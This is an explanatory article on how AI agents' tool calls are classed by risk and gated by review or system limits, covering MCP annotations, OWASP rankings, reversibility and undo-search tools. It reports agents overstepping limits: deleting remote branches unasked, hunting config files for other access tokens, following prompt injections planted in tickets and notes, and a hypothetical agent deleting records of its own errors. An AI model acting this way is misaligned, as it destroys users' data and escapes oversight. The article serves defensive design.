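# Destructive, costly and tenant-scoped tools: how risk classes decide which AI tool calls need review

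## Tool calls and the three risk classes

A tool is a software function that a language model can ask to run, such as a database query, a web search or a file deletion. To make a tool call, the model supplies the function's name and arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. Agents now use tool calls to edit code, answer customers and spend money, so their developers have to decide which calls can run immediately, which should wait for a check and which should never run.

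Three classes of tool make it hard to decide which calls need review. Destructive tools delete or overwrite things. Costly tools use up money, computing time or a limited quota. Tenant-scoped tools read or change data that belongs to one customer among many. Each class causes harm in a different way, so a check that catches one kind can miss another. Developers can have a person or a second model review a call before it runs and stop it if necessary. They can also build a limit into the surrounding system, such as a credential that can't access the data in question, which holds whatever call the model makes. Developers have to decide where review is enough and where they need a system limit.

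### The loop, and where review fits into it

A model never runs a tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, describes a loop that comes down to these steps:

1. The client, which is the program that runs the model, sends it the user's message and a list of tools. Each entry describes a tool and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request, with the name of a tool and values for its arguments, and stops.
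3. The client reads the request and decides whether to carry it out.
4. If it does, the function runs, often on a server: a separate program that offers tools to clients.
5. The client adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which writes either another request or a final answer.

OpenAI documents much the same exchange for its own models. The client also stands between the model and the server in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering and calling tools, so step 3 is the natural place for review. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the user a call's arguments before sending it. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

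Some tools, such as web search and code execution, are an exception to this arrangement because they run inside Anthropic's infrastructure. One client request can trigger several of these calls before any response comes back. The client usually sees them only after they have run, so it effectively approves them when it enables the tool.

At step 3, a call runs, waits for an answer, or is refused by the client. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, users write allow, ask and deny rules for patterns of calls. The client checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Docker's *Permissions* describes the same three outcomes for its agent software but puts allow ahead of ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore interrupt the user in Claude Code but run without asking in Docker's system. Someone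 moving rules from one client to the other could easily overlook this difference.

If a Claude Code user refuses a call and types a reason, the client passes the reason to the model, which continues the task and can try something else. The model cannot influence the client's rules. Instructions in a prompt affect which calls the model attempts, but not which calls the client allows.

### A support assistant with four tools

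In this invented example, a software firm keeps the data of several hundred customer companies in one system. Each company is a tenant, meaning a customer that shares the system with others. The firm's assistant answers support tickets and has four tools.

| Tool | What one call does |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket(ticket_id)` | Returns the text of a support ticket |
| `delete_account(account_id)` | Removes a user's account and everything stored in it |
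| `run_market_search(query)` | Searches a paid market database at $0.40 a call; all running copies of the assistant share a limit of 60 calls a minute |
| `get_invoices(company_id)` | Returns the invoices of one customer company |

The harm from `delete_account` happens in a single call and may be permanent. If the firm keeps deleted accounts for thirty days, the action is reversible, meaning that a later action can undo its effects, fully or at a known loss. If the firm keeps nothing, the loss is final. In either case, a reviewer can prevent all of the harm by stopping that call.

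The risk with `run_market_search` is the total cost of many calls. Each search costs $0.40, which no sensible reviewer would refuse, but the 251st search exceeds a $100 budget and may look exactly like the first. An assistant stuck in a loop at the full 60 calls a minute spends $24 a minute, or $1,440 an hour. The rate limit, a cap on how many calls a service accepts in a given time, slows the spending but doesn't limit the total. Because all copies of the assistant share that limit, one runaway copy can also use up the others' allowance.

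`get_invoices` destroys nothing and costs almost nothing, but it can do harm by returning data that the person using the assistant has no right to see. The call `get_invoices(1041)` is correct when an employee of company 1041 asks for the invoices and a breach of confidence when an employee of company 2207 does, although the text of the call is identical. The Model Context Protocol advises server developers to treat identifiers for things like shopping baskets as only names, and to check on every call whether the caller has a right to what is named. The same advice applies to company numbers, since knowing the number 1041 should not be enough to see that company's invoices.

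The classes describe ways a call can do harm, so the same tool can fall under one, two or all three of them, depending on its arguments and on who is asking. If the assistant calls `delete_account` with the number of an account at the wrong company, the call is destructive and crosses a tenant boundary. A market search is costly, but a query that quotes a customer's unannounced plans also sends that customer's data to an outside service. Even `read_ticket`, the mildest of the four tools, is tenant-scoped, since tickets belong to companies.

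### Why an agent makes a harmful call

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model reviews tool calls in place of the user. It gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager help, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another case, an agent hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because it resembles ordinary problem-solving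 and involves no hostile reasoning.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. The log has a similar case: a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The support assistant would make the same kind of mistake if two customers each had an employee called M. Keller and it deleted the wrong one's account.

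In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a set of stored secrets to a web address "for validation". The support assistant is exposed through `read_ticket` because anyone who can open a ticket can write text that the model will read. A ticket might include a request for company 1041's invoices "to complete verification". Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel with nothing to reliably separate them. Each defence makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out.

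The last possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. In a hypothetical case, an assistant deletes an account because the records in it document the assistant's own errors. Anthropic gives no example from its log and wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice. The post dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, several releases ago, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

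Anthropic's remedy for all four is to block the action. That is plainly right for a system limit, since a credential without delete permission stops an overeager deletion as well as a malicious one. Review is less consistent because the reviewer has to recognise that something is wrong. An injected request for another company's invoices may stand out because nobody in the conversation asked for it. But an honest mistake can produce a call that looks just like the correct one, and a reviewer who sees only the call and the user's message may be unable to tell which of two people named M. Keller is the right one.

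### The classes in OWASP's list of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes rankings of security risks that many developers use as checklists. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten risks for applications that use language models. Two entries bear directly on tool calls. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, the largest rise of any entry.

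Unbounded consumption closely matches the costly class. The entry covers applications that don't adequately control usage. The new edition shifts its emphasis from attacks that knock a service offline to what Invicti describes as cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger computation that is very expensive for the victim. Costs can also rise without an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, including retries of a step that keeps failing.

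OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the 2025 edition of its risk list, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It names three root causes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the same three in its account of the 2026 edition. Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or features within tools, that its task does not require. Excessive permissions means that a tool has more access to other systems than it should. OWASP's example is a tool for reading one user's documents that logs in with an account that can open every user's documents. Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent approval, as when a tool deletes a user's documents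 without the user's confirmation.

OWASP shows the difference with a mail assistant that is only meant to summarise messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any one of three changes would have prevented this: a mail tool with no send function, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

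Of OWASP's three remedies, only requiring confirmation is a form of review. Removing tools and narrowing permissions are system limits, which work even if nobody notices that a particular call is wrong. If the support assistant exists only to answer questions, `delete_account` is excess functionality and the firm should remove it. If `get_invoices` runs under a database login that can read every company's records, the login has excess permissions and should be narrowed. If the assistant needs to delete accounts but does so without confirmation, the firm should add a confirmation step. OWASP's guidance thus leans towards review for destructive actions and towards limits for access to other people's data. It also advises developers to put authorisation in the systems behind the tools rather than leave the decision to a language model. It lists rate limits separately, among measures that reduce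 damage but don't prevent it.

The tenant-scoped class has no entry of its own. Parts of it fall under excessive permissions, sensitive information disclosure (ranked second), and weaknesses in the similarity search that many AI systems use to find documents (ranked ninth). SC Media notes that these search weaknesses may let an attacker infer what another customer's documents contain even when authentication controls are in place.

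OWASP based earlier editions of its rankings on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, ReversingLabs reports, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to change an entry's rank where it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of hundreds of specialists.

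The list therefore still mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first but would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP explains that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but a low count could also mean that attacks are rare. Incidents involving agents may follow a different pattern, since Help Net Security's article on a separate OWASP review is headlined *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The rise of excessive agency has firmer support. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity singles it out as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

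### Five views on how to control a call

According to course slides from UT Austin, designing any permission system comes down to deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Four of the main approaches address when it must ask.

The simplest approach is to label each tool. A developer marks `delete_account` as destructive once, and every client treats it accordingly. MCP has a field for these labels, called annotations. A second approach rates each call by its arguments and by whether its effects can be undone, so deleting an empty trial account is treated differently from deleting one with six years of records. The calls that either approach flags still need review. One option is to have a person approve or refuse each call. Another is to use a reviewer model, which can check every call consistently and without long delays.

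System limits answer the first question. According to a University of Vermont guide, the Claude Code client checks its permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox, a closed-off area for running commands, regardless of what a command does. In the ReversingLabs article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, argues for spending less on making models hard to fool and more on restricting what a fooled model can reach. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects in the same article to reflexively adding more gates of any kind. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that developers would do better to detect failures fast and let the system adapt. His argument is easier to accept for a search that costs forty cents than for deleting an account that no one can restore.

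## Labels declared by the tool's author

A tool's author has the code and usually knows better than anyone what the tool does. A client receives a name, a description and a list of arguments, which may not show whether `archive_record` moves a record or erases it. If the author states this once in the tool's definition, every client can use the information without inspecting the code or calling a second model.

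This matters most when clients and tools come from different people. A user may connect an agent to a dozen servers written by strangers, and no client developer can keep rules for all their tools by name. With a shared vocabulary, one rule such as "ask before any destructive call" also covers tools that nobody had written when the client shipped. MCP is used widely enough to support such a vocabulary. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. Checking a label is also quick and gives the same answer every time. A prompt injection can't change the label, because it is in the tool's definition, not in the text the model reads during a task.

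### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added tool annotations in its March 2025 revision. Four of them are true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour, each with a default that applies if the author leaves it out. An MCP blog post matches each hint to something a client can do.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Client behaviour it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
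| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | Treat the output as untrusted |

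The destructive hint applies only to tools that aren't read-only. A false value means the tool only adds data, for example by opening a new ticket.

By default, an unlabelled tool is assumed to be the worst case, one that changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside systems. The defaults are this cautious because failing to ask about a deletion can lose a customer's records, while asking about a harmless call wastes a few seconds. They also give authors a reason to add labels, since a client that applies the defaults will keep interrupting users over harmless tools until their authors label them.

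### Labelling the support assistant

An honest author would label the support assistant's four tools roughly like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | true | false | true | true |
| `delete_account` | false | true | true | false |
| `run_market_search` | true | false | true | true |
| `get_invoices` | true | false | true | false |

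The open-world label on `read_ticket` is a judgement call. The firm stores tickets in its own database, which suggests `false`. But outsiders write the tickets, and the label is meant to warn clients about text from outsiders, which suggests `true`.

A review policy follows almost mechanically:

1. If a tool is destructive or has no labels, ask a person before each call.
2. If a tool is read-only, run the call at once.
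3. If a tool only adds things, run the call unless the assistant has already read output from an open-world tool. In that case, ask.

Under this policy, `delete_account` waits for a person to review it, which is the right result for the destructive class. The other three tools run immediately. `run_market_search` runs without review however much the assistant has already spent, because a search alters no data. `get_invoices` has the most reassuring labels of the four, although it can expose one customer's invoices to another.

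More careful labelling would not fix this, because none of the hints covers price, quota or tenant. The author could mark the search tool as destructive to force a prompt, but users would then see a data-loss warning before every forty-cent search and still have to keep the running total themselves. The hints don't mark private data either. Vaughan points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a tool correctly labelled read-only and closed-world could still read passwords from local files.

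### How far `idempotentHint` helps with retries

Of the four hints, `idempotentHint` comes closest to covering cost, because retrying a call can mean paying twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay an invoice and gets no acknowledgement, so the client can't tell whether the payment went through. If it sends the call again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may stay unpaid, and if it issues a refund to be safe, it may refund a payment that never happened.

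If a tool is naturally repeatable, such as one that sets a customer's address, a client can rely on a true `idempotentHint` and send the call again. With payments, two identical calls may be two intended payments. The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to both attempts so that the server can recognise the second as a repeat. The hint can't include a key. A tool that accepts one can declare it only among its own arguments, so each client has to learn how each tool does this.

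Retries have become more important since the July 2026 revision of the protocol. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients can no longer resume a response that breaks off midway and must send the request again with a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to spot the repeat. The same revision lets a tool stop partway through a call to ask the user something, after which the client re-sends the original call with the answer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* notes that this is also a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

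Tool authors disagree about what the idempotent hint means. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for developers, labels a tool for deleting users idempotent because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. Vaughan labels a similar tool non-idempotent because deleting twice is not the same as deleting once. Nuxt's reading fits the definition better, provided the system never reassigns a deleted user's account number. According to StackOne's *mcp tool annotations*, the integration company generates its other labels from each action's declared effects but never infers the idempotent label.

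Even a correct label can mislead a client about the cost of retrying a call. Repeating a market search changes nothing in the database, so `idempotentHint` is true. But if the provider bills every attempt, a client that retries a failing search a hundred times could spend $40.

### Of what use is a label that cannot be trusted?

A dishonest or careless author can mislabel a tool. For example, a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the project was reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title.

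As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol project called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on their labels, but labels from a server that someone found on the internet are informational at best. The project concedes that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installing a server as the sign of trust.

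Hosmer's position is stricter than it needs to be, because a false label does harm mainly when it makes a tool look safer than it is. If an untrusted server marks a destructive tool as read-only, the user loses the prompt, whereas marking a harmless tool as destructive only adds an unnecessary one. A client can therefore safely let any server's labels add prompts and let only trusted servers' labels remove them.

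The project also separates hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract must always hold, so something has to enforce it, such as the authorisation system or the environment in which the tool runs. MCP doesn't enforce labels this way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t believe everything you read* that the protocol doesn't check a tool's documented behaviour against its code. A tenant boundary must be a contract, because a label such as "returns only the caller's own invoices" would be useful only if it were always true, and the server can make it true only by checking each caller's rights.

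### Risk from combinations of tools

Labels describe one tool at a time, but some of the worst outcomes require several tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". When a model has all three, a prompt injection can make it read the private data and send it out. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine.

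The support assistant has all three capabilities. `read_ticket` brings in text written by strangers, `get_invoices` reads private data, and `run_market_search` sends its query to an outside company. All three tools are correctly labelled read-only, so the policy above would let the whole sequence run without anyone's approval. The assistant also replies to whoever opened the ticket. Private data can leak more easily through that reply than through a search query, and the reply has no label because it isn't a tool call.

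The risk therefore depends on the combination of tools in a session, and it changes whenever a user connects another server. `openWorldHint` helps a little, since a client could use it to detect that a session mixes internal data with outside communication. A commenter on Willison's newsletter suggested labeling tools for each of the three capabilities and having the client use those labels to block any sequence of calls that combines them. This would be inconvenient, because a support assistant routinely reads a customer's ticket, looks up the invoice and writes back.

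### How clients use the hints

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes more use of the hints than most clients. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to a tool with a destructive label always requires approval, even if the tool also has a read-only label. The rule dates from February 2026, when colby-oai (2026), in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, changed the code so that the client requires approval when it finds a destructive label, before checking any other hint.

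Users can also turn the hints into blocks. In OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, the setting `destructive_enabled` allows or blocks all of an app's tools that are labelled destructive, and `open_world_enabled` does the same for open-world tools. The client enforces the block but relies on the tool author's label, so a deletion tool wrongly labelled non-destructive would remain available. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode called "writes" that was added to Codex in July 2026. In this mode, read-only tools run without approval, all other tools need it, and each approval covers a single call. The approval need not come from a person, since OpenAI lets users send requests triggered by annotations to a reviewer model.

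Most other clients ignore the destructive hint. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary MCP call through 41 open-source clients and developer kits under default settings. Only Codex based its decisions on annotations. Qwen Code used a reviewer model, and in the remaining 39 a destructive label changed nothing. Seven of those 39 prompted the user for ordinary calls anyway, though VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. The other 32 had no approval step.

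Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when the client ignores a label. They built a server with a note-deletion tool labelled destructive and planted, in the list of notes, an instruction to delete a second note. They then ran five low-cost models through four developer kits. One model never attempted the planted deletion. The other four attempted it 180 times, and every attempt succeeded.

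The Model Context Protocol post attributes the uneven use of labels to a split among the protocol's users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than the protocol has. According to the post, no client lets users filter tools by their labels. The closest feature in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

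### Missing labels and wrong labels

Several researchers have measured how many tools lack labels. The answers differ mainly because of how each sample was drawn.

| Source | Sample | Tools with no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in the official registry | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without one dominant publisher | 47.2% |
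| Afsar | 2,766 tools on locally run servers, drawn at random from the registry | 58.8% |

The first figure is inflated because a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found a similar effect in hand-picked samples, where only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. In the random draw, 72 servers labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, which suggests that tool authors either annotate their tools or never think about it. Only one of the 18 tools in MCP's own example server had annotations until early 2026, when olaservo (2026) added the rest.

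Labels can also be defaults rather than the author's considered judgement. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, from a Harvard library of scientific tools, fills in labels by category and marks database queries as read-only by default. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% of tools in the whole registry sample declared a destructive operation.

A missing label does little damage if the client applies MCP's defaults, because the client then prompts the user for approval. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect by pairing a sample of destructive tools with 25 client applications. Under the applications' actual defaults, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application prompted unless a tool's labels declared it safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. This is the best evidence in favour of labels, and most of the gain comes from the rule for unlabelled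 tools. However, among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The remaining 5.4% comes closest to measuring wrong labels. These are destructive tools that their authors declared read-only or non-destructive, on servers with no confirmation step of their own. The true figure may be higher because the automatic search that produced the sample missed many destructive tools. Adding an estimate for those raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients and kits.

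Not all of these labels are mistakes. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, but MCP's hint distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. An author could honestly call a payment tool non-destructive, since a payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing. The problem is the vocabulary, which has no word for an action that only adds something but is expensive or impossible to take back.

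### Proposals for further labels

By March 2026 the community had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features, including labels for secrets, for unsafe output, and for trust and sensitivity. People at GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal after they had problems running MCP. An interest group formed to consider the proposals together. Its charter, which Model Context Protocol dates to 20 April, refers to six proposals and puts four on the agenda, all of them drafts. The group can recommend changes but not make them, and the July revision's changelog lists no change to the four hints.

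The project is wary of adding labels that no client would act on. Jonathan Hefner, one of its maintainers, objected to an early draft of a broad governance proposal because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently. The blog post applies the same test to every new label, along with tests of whether the label needs trust to be useful and whether a private field would do instead. A price label would pass the first test, since a client could add up prices and stop at a budget. The support firm wouldn't have to wait for a standard, because MCP already lets authors attach private fields to a tool and the firm runs both the server and the client. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore the field, and the firm would have to add code to its own client to keep the total.

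The interest group has also not decided whether some labels should change from one call to the next. At present, `delete_account` has the same label for every account because the tool's author writes the label before the model names an account.

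## Rating each call by its arguments and by whether it can be undone

By the time a client decides whether to allow a call, the model has filled in the arguments, and these can matter more than the tool's name. Suppose the support firm gives its assistant a fifth tool, `run_query(sql)`, which runs any command in SQL, the language that most databases use. One call might look up a customer's phone number, another might export a million customer records, and a third might delete the whole table. A fixed label has to cover the worst of these, so a client that follows it would ask a person to approve every phone-number lookup. If the user tires of this and allows every call to the tool, the deletion runs without review too. A client that rates each call can allow the lookup and still stop the deletion.

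Rating the call also lets the client account for circumstances the tool's author couldn't know. For example, deleting an account with six years of records may be a minor nuisance if the firm has last night's backup, but a disaster if it doesn't.

### General-purpose tools

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can do almost anything its user can, so no single risk class fits it. Claude Code therefore rates each shell command by its text. According to Anthropic, it runs `find`, which searches for files, without asking, but in manual mode it prompts the user if the command includes `-delete`. It splits joined commands and checks each part. If it can't parse a command, it asks the user.

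This works for the usual ways of writing a command, but not all of them. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a server, doesn't block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic describes rules meant to restrict a command's arguments as fragile and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

SQL poses a similar problem. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a query beginning with `SELECT`, the SQL word for reading data, isn't necessarily read-only, because it can call functions that do other things. They recommend lowering a call's rating only when it matches a narrow form known to be safe, not just because it lacks an obviously dangerous word.

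An article on DEV Community gives the example of `manage_files`, a tool that reads or deletes files depending on one argument, so it has to carry the destructive label even when it only reads. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes an addition to MCP to deal with this. The client would send the server the arguments it intended to use, and the server would return labels for that call. Those labels would still come from the server, so a client would have no more reason to trust them than the fixed ones.

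### The R0 to R3 tiers

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes StepGate, a system in which a small model on the user's own machine proposes each call and a larger model takes over the difficult ones. Younesi sorts calls into four risk tiers to help decide which ones to hand over.

| Tier | Kind of call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Searching a calendar over a range of dates |
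| R1 | Makes a small, reversible change | Saving an unsent draft; adding a private event; renaming one's own file |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Emailing an outsider; sharing a file with one; moving a meeting and notifying those attending |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file; bulk-deleting emails; deleting a recurring event |

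The tier depends on how reversible the call is and how far its effects reach, not on the tool's name. A narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can therefore get different tiers.

The tiers suit destructive calls better than costly ones. R2 mentions money, but only for calls that change something, so a market search would be R0 however much it cost.

StepGate requires more confidence in the small model's proposal when the risk tier is high, but Younesi's test doesn't show that this helps. On 52 test tasks, with the same share of steps going to the larger model, the system completed 82.7% of tasks with or without the risk information. Wrong calls in tier R2 or above made up 3.8% of steps with that information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one step. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations and leaves authorisation to a separate layer of ordinary software.

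### What "reversible" means in planning theory

Both parts of Younesi's rule need a definition, and planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, has one for reversibility. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a notation called STRIPS, in which a state is the set of facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, as well as facts that it deletes and facts that it adds. Running action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

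*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means the old facts, minus those that the action deletes, plus those that it adds. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one sequence of further actions, π, leads back to the starting point from every state in *S* where the action can run. In symbols, π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the choice of *S*. Suppose a restore action can bring back a deleted account only if a backup exists. Over the states with a backup, `delete_account` is reversible, because restoring the account returns the system to where it started. Over all states it isn't, because the restore action can't run in some of them. Deciding whether `delete_account` is reversible therefore requires specifying which states the firm's system can be in.

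The definition also shows why overwriting is dangerous. If the assistant changes a customer's address to one in Bath, the database looks the same afterwards whether the old address was in Leeds or York, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the right address in both cases. To be able to undo the change, the client has to save the old address before the call.

Finding an undo sequence can be hard even with a complete description of the system. Faber and colleagues report that deciding whether an action is uniformly reversible over all states is NP-complete, even for undo sequences of limited length, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder for real tools because nobody has listed every fact they change.

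Waghmare and Sufi turn the idea into three requirements for exact restoration by an agent or its user:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is acting can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A firm that keeps deleted accounts for thirty days meets the first requirement, but it fails the second for the assistant if only a database administrator can restore them.

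Their experiments show that an undo command can work as documented and still fail. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second edit. Merging the versions kept that edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved. Another experiment used Git, which records versions of code. After someone else had added a version on top of the agent's, the standard undo removed the newer version and left the agent's in place.

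In the database program SQLite, undoing an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that earlier state would have counted the undo as a success. These cases show that an undo has to preserve other people's later work as well as remove the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi chose them to test particular claims, so they don't show how often undo fails in practice.

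### Repairing an action at a loss

Many actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can repair most of the damage. Database researchers call this compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long database operation into a series of shorter ones, which they called a saga. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating steps amend the part that was completed.

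Compensation doesn't return the system to its earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop can give a refund or store credit, but by then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide what to do about each of these, and may leave some alone.

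Designers of cloud software still use the method. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* uses the term "pivot" for the step after which there is no going back. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises running irreversible steps only after all the critical checks have succeeded. It also warns that compensating steps can fail and that cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund. If the support assistant had to close a customer's account, it could check the customer's identity, settle the last invoice and export the records before deleting the account. A reviewer would then have one call to examine closely, and an error in an earlier step would show up while the account still existed.

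In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply these ideas to agents. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a later action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. They argue that once a compensable action has run and turns out to be wrong, even a more capable model can't avoid the work of repairing it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that a developer who wants mistakes to be easier to repair has to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or delaying the irreversible step.

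MCP's labels can't express compensation at all. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own five-class scale, 118 came out in a different class from the one in their draft registry. These included all 13 tools that the registry listed as compensable. (Their classes run from R0 to R4 and don't correspond to Younesi's tiers.)

### POLAR: looking for an undo before the call

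*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a repair before a call runs, whereas a saga looks for one after something has gone wrong. The program refuses the call if it finds no repair that is good enough. It uses notes that a person writes in advance on how each tool's effects can be reversed, and a record of the current state that it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls that have already run.

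The notes use five relations. Each gives a step a score between 0 and 1, based on *w*, the note-writer's confidence in the entry.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes this one exactly | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another call repairs the effect but leaves a named loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
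| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something that nothing can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The call sends something outside the system | 0 |

For an airline, changing the number of bags on a booking has bounded reversibility, because the agent can change it back on that booking. Changing the flights is compensable, and the loss is the price difference. Spending a single-use certificate is irreversible consumption, and emailing a certificate to a customer is an external side effect.

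When the agent proposes one or more calls that would change something, POLAR does the following:

1. It starts with the last proposed call and works backwards, looking up the possible undo actions for each.
2. It discards entries that are provisional or withdrawn, and checks any conditions against the current state.
3. If a call has only irreversible or external effects in the notes, the search stops and reports that call as the obstacle.
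4. Otherwise it combines the undo actions into complete sequences and gives each sequence the score of its weakest step.
5. If at least one sequence scores 0.80 or more, the calls may run. If none does, POLAR refuses.

Suppose the support assistant wants to suspend an account and then move it to a different price plan. Reactivating the account undoes the suspension exactly, and the note-writer's confidence is 0.95, so that step scores 0.95. The firm can move the customer back to the old plan, but the customer loses a discount. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, this step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The sequence gets the lower score, 0.63. POLAR refuses the sequence because this is below 0.80.

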